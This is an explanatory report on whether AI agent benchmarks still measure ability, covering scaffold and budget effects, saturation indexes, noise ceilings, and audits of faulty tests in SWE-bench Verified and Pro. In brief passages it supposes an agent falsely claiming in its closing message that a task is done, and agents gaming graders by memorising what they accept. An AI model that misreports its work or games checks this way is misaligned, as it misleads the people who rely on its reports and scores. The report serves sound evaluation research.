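# Do benchmarks for AI agents still measure what they claim? Saturation, scope and overfitting in software, web, open-world and database tasks

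## What is an agent benchmark, and what does its score stand for?

An AI agent is a language model that follows an instruction by using tools. It runs a command or clicks a button, reads the result and chooses its next action, repeating this until it finishes or reaches a limit. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, together with the software that runs them and an automatic check on each result. Developers and researchers compare agents by the percentage of tasks they complete.

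Earlier tests of language models resemble written exams. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the model picks a letter and a program compares it with the answer key. An agent has to change something, usually in a copy of some part of the real world. It might repair a program, place an order or correct a record. There can be many ways to make the same change, and the computer the agent works on becomes part of the test. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, conclude that two agents with different time limits and computing resources are in effect taking different tests.

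### One task from start to finish

Suppose a benchmark includes a copy of a small online shop, with its administration pages and database. The agent receives this instruction: "Ruth Okafor ordered the same kettle twice by mistake. Cancel the later order and refund it as store credit." The agent searches the customer list for her name, finds three orders, compares the dates of the two kettle orders, opens the later one, presses the cancel button and picks store credit from a menu. It then reports in a closing message that it has cancelled the order, and the attempt ends.

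The grader then decides whether the agent did the task, using tests, matching rules or a judge. Here it is a short script that queries the shop's database to check that the later order is now "cancelled", that Okafor's credit has gone up by the price of one kettle, and that every other order is unchanged. The agent passes only if all three checks succeed, and there is usually no partial credit.

The script ignores the agent's closing message because it may be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Some tasks require only an answer and leave no changed state to inspect. For these, the grader compares text, or a second language model judges the answer.

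Most benchmark makers also supply a reference solution, which is known to pass the grader. In the shop example it would be the right series of clicks, and in a software task it is typically the fix that human programmers wrote. A reference solution proves that the task is possible, but the grader may still reject other correct solutions, which causes much of the trouble with agent benchmarks.

The pass rate is the share of tasks that an agent passes, so an agent that completes 130 tasks out of 200 scores 65%. Language models behave differently from run to run, so the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Evaluators therefore distinguish pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For an agent that succeeds three times in four, and whose attempts are independent, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 about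 42%. A programmer who can discard bad attempts may care about pass@k, while an airline whose agent deals with customers should care about pass^k.

### Model, scaffold and budget

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, writes the prompt, provides tools, runs the commands the model requests, and shortens the record of earlier steps when it no longer fits in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Evaluators also set a budget, which limits the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and often the time, computer memory and number of tries. A score describes the combination of model, scaffold and budget. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised benchmark of software repairs, therefore lists each result by model, reasoning effort and scaffold. For example,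 Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% at "xhigh" effort in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the gap between the best and worst of six leading models in the standard scaffold. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI reports similar differences on an older test, SWE-bench Verified, where changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

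Most such comparisons run each combination only once, which is a weakness because rerunning an unchanged agent also moves the score. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models with three scaffolds in everyday use, and repeated runs with nothing changed for comparison. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold flipped the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as a plain rerun. On 447 easier tasks, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. Some differences were real, but they went in opposite directions. The scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below both others with one model, but 14 points above one of them on the hard tasks with another model.

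These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the largest effects appear where the scaffold suits the task poorly or the model has little context to work with. Zhang and colleagues cite a drop from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when evaluators moved it from a code-repair scaffold to a general-purpose one. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens, then improved how the scaffold shortened old material and responded to stalled work. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Liu and Han compared finished products that developers had already tuned for coding, and did not restrict their context in this way. Together, the findings support the modest claim that a score is incomplete without its scaffold, but the claim that the scaffold matters more than the model looks too strong for mature coding agents in late 2026.

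It also matters whether a scaffold shifts every score or changes who comes first. If a better scaffold lifted all models by five points, the scores would change and the ranking would not. Rankings suffer when a scaffold suits some models better than others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated this from the results of 22 benchmarks. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and, for a ranking of models over t tasks and s scaffolds, has this form:

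reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

Each V is a variance. V(model) is the lasting difference between models, and the other terms are chance variation from which tasks happened to suit which model, which scaffold happened to suit which model, and everything left over. Adding tasks shrinks the task and leftover terms in the denominator but not the scaffold term. Complete systems, meaning a model with its scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, while the underlying models had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84. Where the main problem was too few scaffolds, even infinitely many more tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1. A leaderboard can therefore be a poor guide to which model is best even when it is a good guide to which product to use.

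Budgets also have uneven effects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, added about 12 points on average. On SWE-bench Pro, nearly doubling the limit to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. Letting agents submit more than once on SWE-bench Pro added 14 points, measured from the first submission to the best result, and most of that gain appeared even when agents weren't told whether their earlier submissions were right. Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic's engineers moved the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, by 6 points by changing only the computing resources, though extra memory moved the SWE-bench score by only about 1.5. *Holistic Agent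 Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) found across 21,730 attempts that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in the majority of runs.

### Four domains

In software benchmarks, the agent receives a code repository and a written description of a bug or missing feature. It may read and edit files and run commands. The grader then checks that certain tests that failed before the change now pass, and that others that passed before still do.

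Web benchmarks give the agent a browser and a task, such as making a purchase or changing an account. The agent can click, type and move between pages. Graders check the address and content of the final page, the text of an answer, or the site's stored records. WebArena, an early example with working websites from four domains, was hard at first. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the best agent, which ran on GPT-4, had a success rate of 10.59%.

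Open-world games put the agent in a large simulated world with a goal such as making a particular tool or staying alive. The agent may explore, gather materials, build and fight. Success is measured from the game's state: whether the tool is in the inventory, how many milestones the agent has reached, or how long it survived. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) lists one such simulator, which Fan and colleagues built on Minecraft in 2022.

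In database benchmarks, the agent gets a question in ordinary language and a connection to a database. It may inspect the tables and run queries, usually in SQL. The grader typically compares the agent's answer, or the rows its query returns, with those of the reference solution.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) was an early suite that included versions of these in its eight environments: an operating system, a database, a store of linked facts, a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles, household chores in a text world, web shopping and web browsing. None of its games was an open world in the later sense. A typical task took between 5 and 35 turns. The test set had 1,091 tasks, and 27 models attempted them under one simple scaffold, which required a thought and an action at each turn and dropped old messages once the history passed about 3,500 tokens. GPT-4 came first in six of the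 eight environments, with success rates of 78% on household chores and 42% on the operating system. The older GPT-3.5 beat it on web shopping and on the database, where GPT-3.5 scored 37% and GPT-4 scored 32%.

AgentBench shows how much explanation interpreting a single score can take. To combine results from eight environments, Liu and colleagues divided each score by the tested models' average in that environment. Those averages were 30.7 for web shopping and 3.5 for the puzzles, so one point on the puzzles counted almost nine times as much as one point on shopping. The database score partly measured whether models followed the required output format, since 53% of all attempts on those tasks ended because the model had broken it, and the rules allowed no second try.

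### When a pass can be trusted

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions for a sound result. Task validity holds when an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. If either condition fails, the result may not reflect the agent's ability.

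Suppose the makers of the online shop wanted to test whether an agent can find the right record among similar ones. If they left the later kettle order at the top of the opening page, with a cancel button beside it, an agent that always presses the first button it meets would complete the task without searching. The grader would be correct to pass the agent, but the pass would not show that it can find the right record. This is a failure of task validity, and the easy route is called a shortcut. An impossible task also fails task validity, because no amount of ability is enough to complete it.

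Now suppose the task is sound but the script only checks for the word "cancelled" in the closing message. An agent that changes nothing but says the order is cancelled will pass. This failure of outcome validity produces a false pass, which is incorrect work that the grader accepts. A false fail is correct work that the grader rejects. This would happen if the script required the status "cancelled" but the shop's software records "refunded" when a clerk cancels an order for credit. False passes raise scores and false fails lower them, but seldom by the same amount for every agent. A script that rejects a legitimate method lowers scores most for agents that favour that method, so it can change the ranking. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws of task validity and seven had flaws of outcome validity.

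The word "valid" also has a narrower meaning. Dan and colleagues call a software task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. This definition covers only the instruction and the grader, so a benchmark could meet it while its tasks remained open to shortcuts or had little to do with the ability named in its title.

A benchmark is named for an ability, such as software engineering, but tests only a sample of tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, samples reported issues from popular Python projects. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test result supports claims about the thing the test is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks, most of them not agent benchmarks. It treats the items of any benchmark as a sample from a much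 larger set of possible items, so the sampling method matters. Only 17% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even if an agent passes every sampled task honestly and the grader is perfect, the claim that it has the named ability still needs further support.

### Who relies on the scores

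Developers use benchmarks to present new models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the announcement of a model released in November 2026, includes a table of results by type of work. It lists a score of 41.3%, at high effort, on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners in universities, industry and policy. They were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models but often found them insufficient for decisions about real use. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high one did not guarantee deployment.

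Safety policies draw on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. In safety assessment, underestimating an agent is the more serious mistake. A buyer wants to know what an agent will do at an affordable price, but a safety assessor needs to know what it could do for someone with plenty of money and time. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a low score may only mean that the agent ran out of budget, and they ask evaluators to report performance over a range of budgets.

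## When is a benchmark saturated, and how can that be measured?

A benchmark helps people choose between agents only while better agents score noticeably higher on it. As agents improve, the top scores tend to rise and bunch together, until the gaps between them are no bigger than chance would produce. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, but they have also used the word in other senses, including for scores near 100% and scores that match a human's.

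In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically too close to separate them reliably and are approaching the highest level the benchmark appears to allow, which need not be 100%. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. Scores can then still rise, and a new technique may separate the models again. In slides for the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI V1, a set of abstract puzzles, as a case where this happened.

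Top models can score close together near a benchmark's maximum or well below it, as two of the paper's examples show. On Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. On LiveBench, a general test that its makers update regularly, the top five were just as close together, but at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret the LiveBench result as stagnation.

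Reaching human level is different from saturation, because models that have all passed the human score can still differ from each other. Human scores are also often missing or inconsistently measured. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. Nearly half of the runs beat the median human contestant, but the contest scores still split the top ten models into three distinguishable groups.

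### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1. They start from the standard error of a score, which is roughly how far the score would move if the benchmark's makers had happened to pick other tasks of the same kind. For a pass rate s on n tasks, the textbook formula is √[s(1 − s)/n]. They replace n with a smaller "effective size", n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is normally 0.5:

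SE(s) = √[ s(1 − s) / n^α ]

The next step is the standard error of the gap between the best model, with score s₁, and the fifth best, with score s₅:

SE(gap) = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^α ]

Dividing the actual gap by this error gives R, and the index S follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models tie exactly, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high. They chose the fifth model because most leaderboards list only five to seven recent, capable models.

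Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the best agent scores 80.9% and the fifth-best scores 78.0%. With this gap of 2.9 points, whether the benchmark counts as saturated depends almost entirely on α.

| α | Effective number of tasks | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 57.1 points | 0.05 | 0.997 | very high |
| 0.5 | 22.4 | 12.1 points | 0.24 | 0.94 | very high |
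| 1 | 500 | 2.6 points | 1.14 | 0.28 | low |

The study shrinks n because its benchmarks range from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand, and with the raw n the largest would look unsaturated no matter how close their top scores were. But the default reduction is drastic, treating 500 tasks as 22, and has no statistical derivation.

The bins partly make up for this. A gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors wide to pass the usual 95% test, which corresponds to an S of about 0.02, so the gaps on nearly all benchmarks in the "low" bin would fail that test with the index's own error estimate. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions, has an S of 0.22 with a gap of 11.4 points, or 1.23 discounted standard errors. With the ordinary standard error, the same gap is almost nine standard errors wide and easily passes. The 2.9-point gap in the worked example, however, is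 inconclusive even at α = 1, despite the label "low".

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choices affected the results. When they moved α from 0.5 to 1, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical order), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same bin. Moving α to 0 gave a correlation of 0.88 and kept 23.3% in place. Using the third model instead of the fifth gave a correlation of 0.92 and kept 48.3% in place. They stress that most benchmarks that changed bins moved to a neighbouring one. Even so, the index is much more reliable for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated. Raising α can only lower S, so any count of saturated benchmarks made at 0.5 could shrink at 1 but not grow.

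A second limitation is that the index uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling and the second condition never rules out a benchmark. This is why LiveBench, at 79%, has a higher S (0.99) than Math-500, at 99% (0.92). A high S shows that the leading models' scores are close together, but whether they are also near the true ceiling has to be checked separately.

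### Using the results task by task

The index is easy to apply because it requires only total scores. A more precise method is possible when a leaderboard publishes every agent's result on every task, because the scores of two agents that attempt the same tasks can differ only because of tasks that one passes and the other fails.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) counts the effective size of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, instead of assuming it. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51, so only the remaining 164 could affect their ranking. The effective size depends on which agents are compared. For the top two, which each solved 396 tasks, it was 36.

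To separate two agents at the 95% level, one needs roughly

|b − c| ≥ 1.96 × √(b + c)

where b is the number of tasks only the first agent solves and c the number only the second solves. Neighbours in the top thirty typically disagreed on 61 tasks, so one would have to lead by about 15 tasks, or 3 points. The typical lead was one task. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs passed the test. The method can find differences where they exist: on the full SWE-bench test set, with 2,294 tasks and agents ranging from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

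Dropping the uninformative tasks does not help to separate the leaders. When Liu and colleagues re-scored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that still divided the top twenty, the spread between first and last grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but no neighbouring pair could be told apart. The wider spread contains no new information, although it looks like sharper discrimination. Adding more tasks of the same kind would help very slowly. Liu and colleagues estimate that the benchmark would need about 26,000 tasks to separate a typical untied pair among the leaders.

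Failing to separate two agents is different from showing that they are equal. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, a 2026 analysis of the same leaderboard, makes this distinction. It classed 39 of the 45 pairs in the top ten as underpowered, meaning that there was too little data to determine their order.

It is harder to say whether SWE-bench Verified is saturated or merely stagnant. Dong and colleagues also find that its top ten agents form a single group spanning 3.6 points, whereas in September 2024 the top ten formed three groups spanning 19.2 points. They argue that the agents have not hit a ceiling, because the ten together solve 91% of the tasks, while the best single agent solves 79%. The 91% figure probably overstates the room for improvement. Each task gets ten chances at a lucky or wrongly accepted pass, so the combined total can exceed what any one agent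 could legitimately expect to score. The submissions that Liu and colleagues analysed also date from 2023 to 2025. A leaderboard can look flat because agents have stopped improving or because developers have stopped submitting new ones, and neither method can distinguish these causes.

### What sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text-based benchmarks. Most came from 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The team kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, language and how its makers wrote the questions. The team then tested six hypotheses about what makes benchmarks saturate faster: public test data, English-only content, synthetic rather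 than human-written items, answers from a fixed list, age combined with popularity, and questions that follow templates.

The study counts a benchmark as saturated if its S is at least 0.7. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met this threshold, with 15 in the "high" bin and 14 in the "very high" bin. Few benchmarks stay in the same bin when α changes, so the finding that "nearly half" are saturated is best read as a result at α = 0.5.

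Age had one of the two most consistent effects on saturation in a regression that included all the properties. Without adjusting for the other properties, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a modest difference that was not statistically significant. More popular benchmarks, as measured by citations, were more saturated, but this link was no longer significant after adjusting for age. The link between language and saturation also lost significance after this adjustment, since the multilingual benchmarks were on average 16 months younger than the English ones.

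The other consistent effect was that benchmarks with more test items were less saturated. This is partly because the formula for S includes the number of items, so a larger benchmark gets a lower S for the same top scores. Using more tasks is still sound advice because it reduces chance error, but the correlation is weak evidence for it.

Some evidence suggests that expert curation slows saturation. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, stayed unsaturated through long use. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated but also older, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that age may explain part of the difference.

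They claim that keeping test data private gives no protection against saturation. The sample can hardly support this, because 56 of the benchmarks were public and only 4 were private, and the data are compatible with both no protection and a good deal of it. Even if none of the 4 private benchmarks had been saturated and 29 of the 56 public ones had, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would give a p-value of about 0.11, which is not significant. Comparing the values of S directly is somewhat more sensitive, but with four private benchmarks it would detect only a very large effect.

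Developers hide test data mainly to prevent models from memorising the answers. Even when this works, the top models on a private benchmark can still have similar scores because they have all become good at the tasks.

The sample is even smaller for agents, with only four benchmarks: SWE-bench, two versions of Terminal-Bench, and τ²-bench, which tests conversational agents. Some of their tasks involve a database, but none of the four tests using websites, playing open-world games or answering questions from data. The finding about age may well carry over to those domains, since developers tune agents to old benchmarks just as they tune models, but the study did not test this.

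### When the scoring saturates before the tasks

Most agent benchmarks record only a pass or a fail, and this scoring alone can make models tie. Dong and colleagues showed this by rescoring the same ALE-Bench runs. When they counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, the top ten models went from three groups to one, and S, in a version of the index that compares models task by task, rose from 0.07 to 1.00. Pass/fail scoring discards every difference above the pass mark, so a benchmark that uses it saturates once the leading models clear that mark, even if they could still improve a lot.

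They saw the same loss in a small experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one task, where the agent has to speed up a financial calculation, three models passed on every run. One made the code 10.9 times faster at the median, while the other two made it about 1.3 times faster, roughly matching the reference solution.

However, finer scoring does not always separate models better. SWE-fficiency, which measures how much an agent speeds up real software, officially combines the speedups in a kind of average that failed tasks dominate. That score put all seven models in one group, while a simple pass mark split them into four. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, pass or fail already separated the leading models well, and a finer score separated them less clearly. The tie on ALE-Bench therefore came from a pass mark that had become too easy for most of the leading models, and a benchmark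 whose pass mark is still hard to reach does not have that problem.

### The noise ceiling

Scores can also cluster below 100% because some tasks are faulty. The noise ceiling is the highest score a capable agent could be expected to get without cheating, given those faults.

Suppose a share g of the tasks are sound. In a further share r, the grader rejects some right work, and right work passes with probability q. In the remaining share w, the grader accepts some wrong work, and wrong work passes with probability f. An agent does a fraction p of the tasks correctly, equally often in each group. Then:

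expected score = p × (g + q·r + w) + (1 − p) × f·w

The first part is right work that passes, and the second is wrong work that passes. An agent that does everything correctly has p = 1, which gives:

noise ceiling = g + q·r + w = 1 − r(1 − q)

Only tasks that reject correct work lower the maximum score, while those that accept wrong work raise the minimum to f·w, the score of an agent that gets everything wrong. *SALUS* (2026), an audit of database benchmarks, uses an equation of the same form to estimate how many tasks contain errors when the error checker itself makes mistakes.

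If 80% of a benchmark's tasks are sound, 12% reject correct work three times in four, and 8% accept wrong work half the time, a perfect agent would score 91% (0.80 + 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.08) and an agent whose work is always wrong would score 4%. This 87-point range shrinks a 10-point difference in ability to 8.7 points, so detecting it takes roughly a third more tasks.

The larger problem is that as agents improve, more of their remaining failures are correct work that the grader rejected. An agent that does half of these tasks correctly scores 47.5%, and about 9% of its failures are correct work. An agent that does 95% correctly scores 86.7%, and about 64% of its failures are correct work. The grader's fault rate is the same in both cases, so faults that hardly mattered when the benchmark was new come to account for most of the leading agents' failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use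 Agents* (2026) found that 16 of 150 audited failures were correct work that the grader had rejected. If those graders stay unrepaired, that proportion should rise as agents improve.

If q is the same for every agent, the faults compress the scores but don't change their expected order. If q differs, the faults can separate equally capable agents. Suppose two agents do every task correctly, but one happens to write its solutions in the form the faulty graders accept half the time, and the other never does. In this example, the first scores 94% and the second 88%. That six-point gap is larger than the spread of the top ten on SWE-bench Verified. An agent could also exceed the ceiling by memorising what the graders accept, so a score well above a carefully measured ceiling is suspicious.

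Vague instructions have a similar effect, because even a perfect agent has to guess when a task leaves out something it needs to know. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right answer that the input can resolve, and compares it with the index of Akhtar and colleagues. Saturated mathematics benchmarks had top scores near 100%, while two benchmarks with more ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, saturated well below that. This pattern is consistent with ambiguity setting the limit, but stalled progress would produce the same pattern.

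A plateau therefore does not establish the highest attainable score. As *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) points out, a task that every agent fails may be truly hard, or it may have missing information, a broken environment or a faulty grader. Finding out which requires inspecting the tasks, as OpenAI did when it found tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject working code. Assuming that the remaining failures are noise is just as risky. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) re-labelled parts of fifteen benchmarks considered saturated, removing errors and ambiguities so that 100% was attainable. Models still made real mistakes, which researchers had been dismissing as bad labels.

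### Saturation as good news

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral, although benchmark designers tend to treat it as a defect. If the best models converge near the ceiling of a valid benchmark, it is most likely because they can do the task. A company that wants an agent to process refunds doesn't need a test that ranks ten agents that all process refunds correctly. It can choose between them on price or speed, which a saturated benchmark can still measure.

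This reply is sound, but only under three conditions that the index does not measure. The ceiling must come from inspecting the tasks, because otherwise scores that stall at 79% could be mistaken for mastery. The pass mark must be as high as the user needs. The tasks must also represent the job, which agreement between scores cannot establish. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap* that saturation does not prove a benchmark either valid or invalid. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation worst on a benchmark with known faults, because readers may conclude that a question about ability is settled when the benchmark never tested it properly. Of the 60 benchmarks in their study, 40 had documented problems such as wrong answers, ambiguous items or leaked test data.

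## Do the tests in software benchmarks grade code correctly?

Software benchmarks grade an agent by running tests, which are short programs that call the repaired code and compare its results with the expected ones. In the best-known benchmarks, programmers wrote these tests to check a fix they had just made. The benchmarks use the same tests to grade any other fix an agent writes, and audits have found that the grades are often wrong.

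### How a bug report becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the method that its successors still largely follow. It started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from the code-hosting site GitHub. It kept only those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's test files. It then ran the new tests with and without the rest of each change, and discarded the pull request if no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects.

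Fail-to-pass tests, which must start passing, check the repair itself. Pass-to-pass tests, which must keep passing, catch a repair that breaks something else. The agent reads the issue but never sees the tests. When it finishes, the grader runs both groups on its changes, called a patch, and every test must pass.

The method works well when the tests check the behaviour that the issue describes. In one task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the issue describes a crash when the function kernS is given the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The test calls kernS on that input and checks that it returns the right expression, so any sensible fix passes.

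In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the reported issue is that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and their test checks for a warning whose exact wording they settled while discussing the pull request. The agent has no access to that discussion, and it fails the test if it simply makes the setting work.

### Two attempts at a cleaner set

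OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove such tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, three developers to a task. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. One rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the filter removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as it could from the roughly 540 that remained, then added others at random to bring the set to 500.

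GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified, with its best scaffold on each. Part of the gain came from an easier mix of tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the filter removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

A year later Scale AI, which supplies evaluation services to AI developers, built a harder successor. Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and say some of the tasks could take a professional days. Scale AI's announcement of the benchmark, also titled *SWE-Bench Pro*, divides them into 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 tasks from the private code of startups. To reduce the risk that models had trained on the public and held-out sets, Scale AI chose projects for them with strong copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who builds on the code to share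 the result on the same terms.

Pro also gave the agent a fuller, human-written specification for each task, with a problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of any new functions the tests would call. The tests still came from the projects' own history. The benchmark was hard at first. Scale AI reported that the best model at launch, GPT-5, scored 23.3%.

### The 2026 audit of Verified

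By February 2026 the best score on Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out how much of the remaining gap came from flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

They judged 82 of these tasks (59.4%) to have serious faults in the tests or the description. The tests in 49 tasks accepted only one particular implementation, and those in 26 checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. The other 7 tasks had assorted problems.

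A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how tests can require one particular implementation. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes, and the issue is a request to make these diagrams use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix put part of this work into a new helper function named get_annotation. The tests import the function by that name, but the issue doesn't mention it. An agent might give the function another name, or write no separate function at all, and still produce correct diagrams. The test file would then crash while loading, before checking any diagrams.

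In a SymPy task, the tests demand too much behaviour. The function nthroot_mod looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p:

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

The issue reports that the function misses the solution x = 0, which always exists when a is a multiple of p. For example, with a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, the answer should include 0 because 289 is 17 × 17. A short extra check fixes this. But the original pull request closed three issues and, among other things, extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The task description covers only one of the three issues, while the tests cover all of them. OpenAI's team often saw models fix the described issue correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

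### What the audit implies about the highest score

If no agent can pass the 82 faulty tasks and the other 418 are sound, the highest possible score on Verified is 418/500, or 83.6%. The record in February 2026 was 80.9%, so on these assumptions the top agent could have passed only about 13 more tasks by writing better code.

The assumption that the faulty tasks are impossible is too strong, though. In the two examples, an agent might guess the name get_annotation but would be unlikely to add support for non-prime numbers unasked. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its team considered almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, a model like GPT-5.2 could solve 449 tasks, or 89.8%.

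One of the 31 comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests need a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the project's later history in training, and its separate probe for memorised answers supported this. The 83.6% is therefore best read as an estimate for an agent that has not seen the answers and does not guess well. A higher score is possible, but something other than skill at repairing code would have to explain it.

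The tasks also have faults that the audit was not designed to find. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, dropped 17 of the 500 tasks from its own scoring. Nine have tests that need the internet, for instance to post a file to a public website, so they cannot run in a sealed environment. The other eight have more basic defects. In two, the reference solution fails its own tests, and in one, the tests pass before anyone has changed the code. Some of the 17 tasks probably worked in 2024 and broke when the software around them changed.

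OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended Pro instead.

### The audit of Pro

The recommendation lasted five months, until OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, agents built on Codex, its coding product, explored each repository, ran tests and studied failed attempts before a researcher made the final judgment. This review classed 200 tasks as broken. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were classed as broken.

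The reviewers sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests demand details of implementation that the instructions never specify.
- Underspecified instructions leave out behaviour that the tests require and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests leave part of the requested feature unchecked, so incomplete work can pass.
- Misleading instructions contradict the tests or point towards the wrong behaviour.

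In OpenAI's example of a contradiction, the agent has to convert entries in a book's table of contents to plain text. The instructions give samples with one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests expect two, so an agent that follows the samples exactly fails the task.

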